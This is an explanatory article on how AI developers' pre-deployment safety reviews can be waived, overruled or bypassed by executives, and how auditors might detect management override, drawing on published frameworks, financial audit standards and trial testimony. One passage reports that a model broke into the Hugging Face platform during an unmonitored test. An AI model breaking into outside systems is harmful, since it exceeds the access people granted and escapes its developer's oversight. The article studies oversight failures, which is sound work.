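# Testing Exceptions, Waivers and Management Override of Pre-Deployment Safety Reviews

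## What is a pre-deployment safety review, and how can a launch get round it?

A pre-deployment safety review is the evaluation and approval that an AI developer's own rules, or the law, require before the developer releases a model or uses it widely inside the company. Reviewers mostly check whether the model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, enable cyberattacks, speed up AI research, or escape its developer's control. Companies began publishing rules for these reviews in September 2023. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

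A *safety framework* is a written policy in which a developer states which dangers it tests for, at what thresholds, and what must happen when a model reaches one. METR found conditions for halting a deployment in only nine of the twelve frameworks, and rules on when to run the tests in nine. These gaps matter because an auditor can test a launch only against written requirements.

Most frameworks began as voluntary promises, but some places now give them legal force. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Some companies therefore keep more than one set of rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, counts more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident as severe harm. OpenAI's own older policy, the *Preparedness Framework*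 (2025), sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The same risk can fall under one document and outside the other, so an auditor has to establish which one applied to a given launch.

### From finished training to release

A hypothetical developer has just finished training a model called Heron and wants to release it on 1 June. The steps below come from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI describes in enough detail for us to trace each one.

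Heron first goes through capability tests. Testers run automated evaluations, each with a preset score that signals possible danger. If the scores are inconclusive, the reviewers can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to misuse the model. The testers use a variant that almost never refuses a dangerous request, rather than the version customers will get, because an attacker may find a way past the refusals. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what people may later be able to do with the model.

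The testers send their results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. Suppose the panel concludes that Heron has reached the "High" threshold in biology, meaning it could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological threat. The developer may then release Heron only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. So the developer also tests the safeguards, which are the training that makes Heron refuse, monitoring for misuse, and limits on access. A Safeguards Report lists the ways the harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk.

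Once the panel has both reports, it makes a recommendation, and the company documents the reasoning. The panel can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose other conditions, such as limiting access to vetted customers. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision, and the board can reverse it. When Heron launches, the company publishes a *system card*, which some companies call a model card, describing the model's tests and safeguards.

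This has happened in real launches. In *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, and that the release therefore needed stronger safeguards.

Specialists review and executives decide at most other developers too. In the frameworks that METR compared, executive officers make the final decision at Microsoft, senior leadership makes it at Amazon, and the chief scientist makes it at Cohere. At Naver, a South Korean company, the board or a risk management committee decides.

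Safety reviews no longer happen only before public release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to practical use by employees, and another before it reaches outside customers. The company also wrote that it had held back the model GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

### The terms for a departure from the review

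An *exception* is a legitimate departure from a review requirement, approved for one case before the launch. For example, suppose the developer's rules require an outside laboratory to run Heron's biology tests, but the laboratory has no free staff in May. On 20 May the executive in charge of the rules agrees in writing that the developer's own biologists may run the same tests this once.

Suppose the tests show that a certain way of phrasing requests gets past Heron's biology filter, and the repair will take until the end of June. If the responsible executive still lets Heron launch on 1 June, that is a *waiver*, an exception that lets a launch proceed despite a known unmet requirement or a known open fault. The biologists' substitute test is an exception but not a waiver, because it leaves no known gap. Both belong in the *exception register*, a log of every exception, including waivers,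 with its reason, approver, conditions and expiry date. The entry for the filter might record that only vetted customers may use Heron and that the waiver expires on 30 June.

Reviewers can also be *overruled*, which means that someone with the authority to decide openly rejects their advice within the review process. For example, the reviewers may advise a delay, and the chief executive may hear them out, record the reasons for going ahead, and launch anyway. That may be a bad decision, but the process has worked as intended.

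*Management override* occurs when a senior person uses their position to defeat a control that is supposed to apply to them. The same chief executive might tell the head of testing to leave the filter fault out of the report, or have an engineer disable the check that stops an unapproved model from going live. The launch date and commercial motive may be the same as in an overrule, but nobody, including the board, can see that there was a disagreement.

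A *bypass* is a launch that goes ahead with neither the required review nor an approved exception, whoever caused it. For example, Heron might go live on 1 June because an engineer ran the wrong release script, with no executive involved. An override often leads to a bypass, though the paperwork may look complete.

If the panel then signs on 9 June, the sign-off is an *after-the-fact approval*, meaning an approval given or recorded after the launch it should have authorised. An auditor cannot take it as evidence that anyone could still have stopped the launch. But it does not prove bad faith, since the panel may have agreed by telephone on 30 May and been slow with the form.

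### Five ways a review can fail to bind

The simplest failure is for the developer to skip the review. This can happen without anyone refusing to do it, because someone first has to decide whether a launch needs one. The Preparedness Framework applies to new or updated deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report covers, and the advisory group decides unclear cases. If the product team labels its next model "Heron 1.1, minor update" and never asks the panel whether it needs a review, no form will be missing, so an auditor has to check the label and who chose it.

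A developer can also shorten the review. OpenAI's framework sets no minimum number of days, and a fast review with good automated tests may be sound. The framework's fast track for the panel's work is meant for a risk of severe harm that develops rapidly, not for meeting a launch date. A review's quality depends more on what the testers leave out than on how long it takes. Anthropic (2026), a policy page, still lists the shortfalls the company found in October 2024 when it reviewed the first year of its own framework. Some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Tests without them can make a model look weaker than it is. The company judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low and said that it was now tracking such gaps.

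The third failure is a review of a different version of the model from the one released. Developers keep adjusting a model until late in the process, so the panel may have approved the 10 May version of Heron while customers get the 1 June version. Some difference is normal, and the low-refusal variant used in the capability tests is deliberately different. Not every change calls for a new review. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures when it fine-tunes or compresses a model that it has already found to be below the High threshold, unless it has reason to believe that capabilities have risen significantly. An auditor therefore needs to know exactly which saved copy of the model the testers used, which one went live, and whether anyone assessed the difference between them at the time.

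Sometimes people do the review work, or at least write it down, only after the launch. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would stop holding. Such a document can change the decision about Heron only if it is written before 1 June. By 20 June its author would already know how the first weeks went and could only use it to defend the decision. A late system card matters less if the internal reports were complete on the day of the launch, so auditors should distinguish late publication from late review work.

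Finally, the company can reinterpret or change the rule. In a small example from Anthropic's list, the company finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval in its policy had run out. In the next version of the policy, it clarified how to count the interval and lengthened it to six months. It said that the extra days had allowed better tests and that a longer interval would avoid rushed ones. That may well be right, and the company disclosed the lapse itself, but the same delay would not count as a lapse under the new policy.

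Rules in this field also change quickly. Anthropic's page lists eight versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from September 2023 to May 2026, and a ninth, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Five of the nine date from 2026, so auditors would have to apply different texts to a launch in April and one in June of that year. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. The company had stated in the 2025 text that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. A rewrite at such a moment can be overdue maintenance or a way to remove an inconvenient rule, and the date alone does not show which.

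### Who checks the reviewers

Auditors use *control* to mean any step that should prevent or catch a failure, such as requiring the panel's recommendation and an executive's decision before release. Many companies assign responsibility for controls using the Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines model. The first line is the operating teams. At Heron's developer, these are the people who train, test and ship the model, and they are responsible for its risks. The second line is the risk and compliance functions, which write the rules, monitor how the operating teams apply them and object where necessary. The third line is independent audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board.

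A safety advisory panel fits best in the second line because it takes part in every launch, which also means it cannot audit itself. The EU's code of practice divides responsibilities in a similar way. In the passage METR reproduces, signatories must assign responsibility for owning the risks, for supporting and monitoring the work, and for giving assurance about it to the board or another independent body. They need not have an internal audit function, which the code lists as a possible holder of responsibility only "if available".

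*Internal audit* is a function inside a company that checks its controls and reports to the board as well as to management. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, list release gates and override controls among the things it could examine at an AI developer. As of December 2025, they found that outside evaluators tested particular models and safeguards and certifiers looked at information security, but they found little evidence that anyone checked whether companies complied with their own safety frameworks, including their release rules.

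Such a check has two parts. The first looks at the control's design, meaning whether it would stop an unreviewed launch if everyone followed the rule. Suppose Heron's developer has a release tool that publishes a model only after the panel enters a code. An auditor would ask whether the tool also covers models for staff use, and whether the person who requests a release can also enter the code. The second part looks at *operating effectiveness*, meaning whether the control worked each time the developer needed it. The auditor checks whether each of the year's launches had a valid code, entered in time. If there were twenty launches and only nineteen such codes, the control failed in operation once, even if it was well designed.

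The auditor can easily get the number twenty wrong. If the auditor copies the list of launches from the panel's own files, it will omit any launch that never went to the panel, and the result will be nineteen out of nineteen. A *completeness test*, which checks that a record leaves nothing out, guards against this. The auditor starts from an independent source, here perhaps server logs or billing data that show which models customers could use.

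### Why override is a separate problem

Most controls rely on one person checking another. This works well for mistakes and for a junior employee who cuts a corner, because the colleague who notices has no reason to keep quiet, but it works badly against the people who run the controls, who can switch them off. A chief executive who wants to release Heron on 1 June may also appoint the reviewers, set their budget and decide who gets an account on the release tool. OpenAI's leadership, for example, appoints the advisory group's chair and appoints its members for one-year terms. There is nothing sinister in this, and most companies fill internal committees the same way, but it means that an extra signature from a subordinate adds little protection against the person in charge.

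Override also makes the evidence unreliable. When an engineer forgets a step, the record shows a gap, but an executive who overrides the review can have the gap filled. Twenty launches with valid codes would pass the test of operating effectiveness even if the panel had entered one of the codes on an executive's instructions. Executives have the strongest reason to interfere when the most money or prestige is at stake, so that launch may well be the one with the most dangerous model.

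This is the main reason internal audit reports to the board, the one body inside the company with authority over the chief executive. It is uncertain how well that works at AI developers. Gomez and colleagues, citing earlier work by Jonas Schuett, mention that it is difficult to keep auditors truly independent in fast-moving companies that their founders still lead. If a founder also dominates the board, an auditor who finds an override has no one inside the company to take it to.

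## When may executives overrule a safety review, and when is it a bypass?

Accountants had to separate acceptable departures from unacceptable ones long before AI developers did. In 1992 the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint body of American accounting and audit associations, published *Internal Control – Integrated Framework*. Many companies use the framework, which COSO revised in 2013, to organise their financial controls. COSO defined management override as overruling prescribed procedures "for illegitimate purposes", meaning for personal gain or to make the company's finances or compliance look better than they are. An executive who hides a failed test so that Heron seems to comply with the safety framework fits that definition even if they make no money from it.

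COSO contrasted override with *management intervention*, a departure from the same procedures "for legitimate purposes". It considered some intervention unavoidable because nobody can design controls for every event, and staff may mishandle an unusual case by following the ordinary steps.

Intervention and override differ in purpose, which an auditor cannot see. COSO also described a more visible sign. Managers who intervene generally do so openly and document it or tell the appropriate people, while managers who override usually do neither because they want to hide what they did. This sign can mislead, because an honest executive in a hurry may write nothing down and a dishonest one can write a convincing memo. So the auditor also needs to know who was entitled to make the decision and what that person knew at the time.

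### Who holds the decision at three developers

OpenAI publishes the most detail, in Appendix B of its Preparedness Framework, which it was still relying on when it classified Astra in September 2026. The appendix leaves the decision to the chief executive, subject to reversal by the board. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) cannot "filibuster", or stop a launch by never finishing its review, because OpenAI's leadership "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation".

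Taken alone, that clause would let the chief executive launch Heron without hearing from the panel. But the framework still requires tests and safeguards, so the most natural reading is that leadership may launch without the panel's opinion but must still meet those requirements. An auditor who finds that an executive decided without the panel should therefore look for the test results and safeguards evidence before calling the launch a bypass.

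There is also a limit to the risk an executive may accept. OpenAI commits in its Frontier Governance Framework not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that reduce the risk enough. The chief executive can therefore disagree with the panel about whether Heron's remaining risk is acceptable, but cannot agree that it is unacceptable and launch without reducing it.

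The rules on who must be told about a decision are looser. The board's Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can demand reports, but Appendix B does not oblige leadership to tell the committee about a particular overrule before the launch. The directors of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversee the same risks for the EU, so two boards oversee a European launch. The committee's exact powers are also unclear, because the sources describe them differently. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), an article that a user posted to the Chinese news portal, reports that the committee makes the final decision on new models, including Astra. Appendix B gives the power of reversal to the board as a whole. An auditor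 would want the committee's charter and the minutes of its Astra meeting.

In its November 2026 post, OpenAI wrote that its judgements on whether protections are sufficient at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. But under Appendix B, the group reviews every deployment in scope. The post may be loosely worded, but if OpenAI has changed the rule, launching without the group's review might no longer violate it.

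OpenAI's framework has two clauses for unusual circumstances. One is a fast track for urgent risks, which dates from the first, beta version. Under the 2025 text, the panel's chair should also coordinate an immediate response with leadership. The other clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. It sets four conditions, which an auditor can check separately. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the other developer did and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

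Anthropic has changed its rules more. Under version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, staff sent a report on the model's capabilities to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. Those two decided whether the model was far enough below the danger threshold and settled any questions about deployment. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who elect some of the company's directors. An auditor would apply that rule to a launch in 2025.

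In 2026 Anthropic rebuilt the policy around Risk Reports, in which it assesses the overall risk from its models and explains whether it believes the benefits justify that risk. Version 3.2, released in April 2026, gave the Trust the right to request outside review of these reports, approve the reviewers and receive regular briefings. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Under such a rule, launching without the safeguard would need a waiver. A launch in late 2026 that falls short only of an industry-wide recommendation breaks no rule, so it would not appear in the exception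 register.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, also allowed for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The company might then loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments.

Google DeepMind gives the decision to committees. Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that had reached one of the company's critical capability levels could go on general release only after the appropriate governance body judged its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The company named its AGI Safety Council and two other councils as examples of bodies that would approve its response when a model came near such a level. In September 2025 it extended safety case reviews to some large internal deployments.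 It also aims to inform governments if a model at a critical level poses a serious and unmitigated risk to public safety. Because the framework assigns the decision to bodies rather than a named executive, the auditor needs the councils' terms of reference to learn whether anyone can overrule them.

### A test with six questions

An auditor can combine these rules with COSO's distinction. The questions about reasons and notice come from COSO's emphasis on openness, and the question about authority comes from the published decision rights. The other questions follow from the purpose of a pre-deployment review, which is to let an informed person stop or limit a launch.

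1. Did the person have the authority? The auditor reads the rules in force on the day of the launch. If a delegate decided, there should be a dated record in which the chief executive named that delegate.
2. Did the person decide before the launch? The auditor compares the time of the decision with the time at which the first user could reach the model.
3. Did the person have accurate information? This means that nobody misstated or held back what the company knew. It cannot mean that the company knew everything.
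4. Did the person record the reasons? The record should answer the reviewers' actual objection. "Business need" does not answer an objection about a biology filter.
5. Did the person set conditions, such as limits on who may use the model, events that would end its use, and an expiry date?
6. Did the person tell the body above? For a chief executive, that is the board or its safety committee, and the notice should mention that the reviewers disagreed.

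The question about information needs the most care, because honest errors are common in this field. Constantin reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, and that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. If that is right, whoever decided not to monitor the model had bad information, but nobody had lied. The auditor would report a weakness in the company's testing and would have no grounds to allege an override.

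Three of the six answers can make the launch a bypass. If the person lacked authority, decided only after the launch, or relied on a false statement, nobody validly approved the departure. If only the reasons, the conditions or the notice are missing, someone with authority still made a real decision in time, and the auditor reports a badly run overrule. Of these three gaps, a missing notice to the board deserves the most suspicion, because an executive who hides a departure usually wants to hide it from the people who could undo it.

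A finding of management override needs more evidence than a finding of bypass, because the auditor must also show that a senior person knowingly defeated the control.

### Applying the test to Heron

Suppose the panel advises the developer to hold Heron until the end of June because of the fault in the biology filter. On 30 May the chief executive reads the reports, disagrees and writes a two-page memo. She argues that few people know the phrasing that gets past the filter and that staff can watch a small group of customers closely. She limits access to 40 vetted customers until 30 June and sends the memo to the board's safety committee that evening. Heron launches on 1 June. This is an open overrule and passes on every question. She may have misjudged the risk, but the panel, the directors and any later auditor can see who made the decision and why.

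The same memo would fail if she wrote that the remaining risk was too high but that a rival was about to launch. OpenAI's rules, for instance, give nobody the authority to approve a launch on those grounds, and their clause on competitors applies only after OpenAI has confirmed that a rival has released a dangerous system.

An emergency is harder to judge. Suppose engineers discover on a Saturday night that attackers are getting weapons advice from the developer's older model. The quickest fix is to replace it with Heron, whose safeguards block the attack, but the panel cannot meet before Monday. The chief executive calls the panel's chair, checks the completed automated test results, and messages the board's committee that she will switch the models at 2 a.m. On Monday she writes out her reasons, asks the panel to finish its review within a week, and promises to withdraw Heron if the panel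 finds a serious problem.

This passes too, although the full memo is late. Her message shows that the decision came before the launch, and she set a condition that could still change the outcome. The auditor should check that the panel finished its review, because people easily forget such promises once the danger has passed. If the company has declared three emergencies in a year, each in the week of a product announcement, the auditor should examine all of them closely.

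Suppose the head of product tells the panel that an outside laboratory found nothing worrying in its biology tests, although the laboratory has not finished them. The panel recommends release. The chief executive signs on 30 May, records her reasons, sets conditions and informs the board. The approval is worthless even though the file appears to be in order, because the panel, the chief executive and the board all relied on the false statement.

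The auditor can discover this only by asking the laboratory, because the file does not show it. Who overrode the control depends on who knew. If the head of product lied and the chief executive believed him, the head of product alone overrode it. If the head of product misread an email, nobody overrode it. In both cases Heron went live without a valid approval, so the launch was a bypass.

### The Deployment Safety Board cases

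Two past episodes at OpenAI came up in May 2026 at the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of betraying the company's founding mission. Both concern the Deployment Safety Board, a panel that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft to review models before deployment. The panel is separate from OpenAI's board of directors.

In the first, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new GPT model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026), in The Verge, reports that when asked whether, as she understood it, he had been telling the truth, she answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel,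 and testified that there was a "misalignment" between what the two men told her. To be safe, she said, she made sure that the model went through the board.

By her account, Altman told her that the lawyers had found the review unnecessary, rather than claiming to overrule anyone. That meant there was no exception to approve or record. An executive who says the rule does not apply does not have to openly exempt the model on their own authority and answer for it. If her account is right, what he told her was false, and launching the model on that basis would have bypassed the review. But the model did go through review, so this was at most an attempted override. An auditor comparing launches with reviews would find nothing wrong, since both records exist.

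The only public evidence about this episode is one witness's testimony, part of it about what another person told her. An auditor would ask for a written record of Kwon's advice, any messages between him and Altman, and the rule then in force on which models the safety board had to see. Altman and the lawyers may have misunderstood each other. Murati also now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, although she was not uniformly hostile to Altman. She described her criticism of him as "completely management related" and criticised the board's decision to dismiss him in 2023.

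Altman answered in general terms. He disagreed with testimony that depicted him as dishonest and told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, Associated Press). Musk's lawyers had used testimony from Murati and others to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Neither report includes an answer from him about the legal department. OpenAI has dismissed Musk's allegations as sour grapes, aimed at slowing its growth and helping his own AI company.

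The second episode concerns Microsoft. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team and left in 2024 after the company disbanded it, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reported that she did not think the model posed a huge risk, but was concerned that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

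The evidence here goes beyond testimony. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar allegation two years earlier in Kevin Roose's *New York Times* article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024). A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the tests in India had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, the company confirmed that Bing had tested an early version of the model there and that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

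On those facts the deployment fails on timing and is a bypass, because it went ahead without the required review and, as far as is publicly known, without an approved exception. Campbell's view that the risk was small bears on how serious the bypass was, but does not change that conclusion. Any later approval by the safety board would be an after-the-fact approval.

Calling it a management override would go too far, because nobody has published evidence that a senior person at either company knew the review was due and used their position to avoid it. The people running the Bing trial may have thought that a small test in one country did not count as a deployment. It is still unclear who authorised the trial and who at OpenAI knew of it in advance. TechCrunch described the deployment as one of the red flags that led OpenAI's board to remove Altman briefly in 2023. Tasha McCauley, a director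 at the time, testified more generally that the board could not rely on the information it received to make informed decisions. Altman's general denial is also his public answer to that.

### How much discretion should executives have?

The case for wide discretion starts from COSO's point that rules cannot cover every situation. If the panel could block any launch by withholding its opinion, the Saturday-night replacement would have to wait while attackers kept using the older model. A single decision-maker is easier to hold responsible than a committee, whose members can each say they deferred to the others. An executive can also use discretion to be more cautious than the reviewers, for instance by holding back a model the panel has cleared.

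Another argument for allowing overrides is that reviewers see only part of the question. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. A panel that judges one model against one threshold cannot weigh that risk. But every developer can make this argument at the same time, each pointing at the others. An auditor who finds it in a memo should ask which competitor the executive had in mind and what evidence there was about that competitor's safeguards.

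The main argument against wide discretion is that safety reviewers depend on the executives they advise. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, decides on launches, and the same leadership appoints the panel that advises on them. The press report *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* pointed out that OpenAI's 2025 framework did not name the panel's members, which makes the panel's independence hard for outsiders to judge. The report also noted a helpful change, that Altman no longer sits on the board committee that oversees these decisions.

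Executives can also reorganise the reviewers. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed severe risks from its models. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety.

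Drawing on her time as a director, McCauley testified that it is "very suboptimal" for everything to come down to one chief executive while the public good is at stake, and she argued for stronger government regulation. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert witness, made the narrower point that if something needs a safety review, the review has to happen. Schizer's rule is compatible with executive discretion, because an executive can let the review finish and still overrule it.

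Whether one person should be able to launch against the reviewers' advice remains in dispute. Anthropic recommends that, once AI systems can automate AI research, AI companies adopt controls that would restrict even the chief executive from getting round internal rules on how people may use the company's models. A company could treat launches in a similar way, leaving the chief executive free to delay any model but requiring the board's consent before a launch that the panel opposes. The rule would need an exception for emergencies, and directors who meet a few times a year would depend on the chief executive's briefing. It also would not have helped in the case Murati described, where, by her account, Altman had told her that the model did not need a review at all.

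## How do financial auditors look for management override, and what carries over to AI releases?

By her account, Mira Murati learned only by asking Jason Kwon that OpenAI's lawyers might not have exempted the new model. Financial auditors cannot rely on a colleague to ask, so they look for signs of override in every company they audit, including those whose managers they have no reason to distrust.

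Auditors of American listed companies follow *AS 2401*, the fraud standard of their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Auditors in many other countries follow ISA 240, the fraud standard of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its current text, *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), applies to financial periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so companies that report by calendar year will first be audited under it for 2027. The revision strengthens the requirements on testing for override, according to IAASB's fact sheet *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025).

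The British version, *ISA (UK) 240*, which the Financial Reporting Council revised in March 2026, has the same start date. The American standard, AS 2401, may change to match. The PCAOB's page *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, updated in November 2026, lists a project to consider amending it and aligning it with the new ISA 240, but the staff were still developing a plan.

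### Why auditors assume that override is possible everywhere

Auditors normally decide how much work to do on a problem by judging how likely it is, but the IAASB requires them to treat management override as a risk of fraud, and to carry out certain procedures, however low they think the risk is. The board requires this because managers can override controls in unpredictable ways. The level of risk varies between companies, but the board considers it "present in all entities". PCAOB's *AS 2110*, the American standard on assessing risks, also directs auditors to include override among the fraud risks they identify.

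Auditors test for override even when managers seem honest, because a low estimate of the risk would rest largely on records and answers that managers control. Past honesty is also a weak guide. The PCAOB warns that otherwise honest people can commit fraud under enough pressure. At an AI developer, the same approach would mean running the same tests whether or not the chief executive has argued publicly for caution.

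The IAASB says that dominance of a company by one person creates favourable conditions for management override, which is also relevant to AI developers still run by their founders. It does not treat such dominance as a sign of bad intent, and it accepts that requiring the boss's approval can make up for weak controls elsewhere in a small company.

Both boards require auditors to test accounting entries, review past estimates and examine unusual transactions. The IAASB also requires auditors to make some of their work unpredictable.

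### Testing journal entries

A *journal entry* records a change in a company's accounts, such as moving $1 million from one account to another. Systems that handle sales or wages make most entries automatically, but staff make some by hand, and a senior manager can tell them what to enter, as executives did at the telecoms company WorldCom. Managers can also adjust the draft financial statements without making a formal entry.

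The auditor first learns how the company creates and approves journal entries, and asks the staff who process them whether they have seen anything unusual. The auditor then checks that the list of entries is complete, selects some, and examines their supporting documents. The PCAOB requires tests of individual entries even if the company's controls appear to work, because a control that a manager has overridden can look the same as a working one.

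PCAOB staff reported in *Audit Focus* (2025) that they were still finding a large number of deficiencies in how auditors test journal entries. Some auditors of smaller public companies had never tested whether the list of entries was complete. Others had identified suspicious entries but examined only some or none of them, without a good reason. An auditor of AI releases could easily make the same mistakes, for instance by flagging four approvals as odd and accepting a quick explanation for each.

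The PCAOB and the IAASB list nearly the same warning signs for suspicious entries. The IAASB also flags entries made by people with administrator access, and elsewhere lists disabled controls or audit logs as a possible sign of fraud. The table applies these signs to release approval records. This extends the standards, which cover only financial statements.

| Sign in the accounts | Equivalent sign on a release approval | Possible innocent explanation |
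|---|---|---|
| Someone who rarely makes entries made this one | An unusual approver signed | The usual approver was ill and had named a deputy |
| The entry came at the end of the period | The approval came at the end of a quarter or hours before an announcement | The company always signs last |
| The entry has little or no explanation | The approval gives no reason, or only "approved as discussed" | The reasons are in a separate memo |
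| Someone made the entry after the books closed | Someone corrected the review file after the company had closed it | The correction fixed a typing error |
| The entry went to an unrelated or seldom-used account | The team filed the launch under a rarely used category, such as "research demo" | The launch really was a demo |
| The entry has no account number | The approval does not identify the exact saved copy of the model | The form has no field for it |
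| The amount is a round number or always ends in the same digits | The risk ratings or wording match an earlier approval exactly | The two models are nearly identical |
| Someone used administrator access | Someone used an administrator account to enter the approval | The normal system was down |

The row on round numbers is the loosest match. People tend to choose round numbers when they invent an amount, but they are more likely to fake a safety review by copying an old one.

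Any of these signs can be innocent, and how much each means depends on the company's habits. If a developer signed 17 of its last 20 approvals on the eve of the launch, the auditor can learn almost nothing about Heron from a late signature. The end of the quarter may matter less for AI releases than in accounting, where the books close on a fixed date and a manager has a profit figure to reach. A developer that has promised a model at a public event faces its strongest pressure just before that event, so the auditor should have the announcement calendar as well as the financial calendar.

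An approval with several warning signs deserves more attention. Suppose someone entered Heron's approval at 11.40 p.m. on 31 May from an administrator account. The approver was the deputy head of product, who had never approved a launch before, and the reason field reads "approved as discussed". The auditor would ask who took part in the discussion, then look for the messages, the panel's reports and any document that gave the deputy authority. The deputy may have a delegation dated 28 May and a full memo in another folder, which would settle the matter. If the deputy has only a verbal explanation, the auditor should keep investigating, since PCAOB staff expect auditors to examine supporting evidence and not rely on inquiry alone. Comparing the times on these documents with the time of the launch is a separate test.

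### Looking back at close calls

Accounts contain many *estimates* of figures that nobody can know yet, such as how much of the money customers owe will never be paid. A manager who wants to report a higher profit can choose the optimistic end of the plausible range for each one, and each choice may look reasonable on its own.

To detect management bias, the PCAOB requires auditors to compare last year's estimates with what actually happened. If a company expected to lose $2 million on unpaid bills in each of three years and lost $5 million every time, its managers may be biased toward low estimates. The IAASB requires a similar review. If auditors find signs of bias, such as a change of method that new circumstances or information don't explain, they have to reconsider the estimates as a whole.

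Safety reviewers also make judgements that could reasonably go either way. For example, Heron may do well on an automated biology test and poorly in a study with human novices, and someone has to decide whether that adds up to a High rating. An auditor can look back at such decisions in four steps:

1. Define a close call before looking at any results. It might be a case where reviewers disagreed in writing, where a score fell within a set margin of a threshold, or where the panel asked for more evidence.
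2. Collect every close call over a period, including those on models that the developer delayed, restricted or dropped.
3. Record which way each one went, who decided it, and on what reasoning.
4. Find out what anyone learned later, from new tests, outside researchers or incidents.

Suppose the auditor finds eight close judgement calls at Heron's developer over two years, and all eight went towards launch. If each call were independent and equally likely to go either way, the probability of this result would be 1 in 256, or about 0.4%, which is low enough to justify asking why.

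Eight launches in a row do not prove bias, because 1 in 256 is the probability of that pattern if each close call is a coin toss, not the probability that the executives are fair. The odds may not be even. Perhaps the developer calls in its panel at the first hint of danger, so most of its "close" cases are fairly safe. If a careful and neutral reviewer would have cleared 80% of them, eight launches in a row would happen by chance about 17% of the time. At 90%, it would happen about 43% of the time.

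The auditor's conclusion can depend heavily on how often neutral leaders would resolve close calls towards launch. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer's leaders are biased, and that biased leaders would resolve 95% of close calls towards launch. Biased leaders would then resolve all eight towards launch about 66% of the time. If neutral leaders would do so for half of close calls, seeing all eight go towards launch should raise the auditor's estimate of bias from 10% to about 95%. If neutral leaders would do so for 80% of them, the estimate should rise to only about 31%. The auditor cannot tell from the eight decisions which rate is right.

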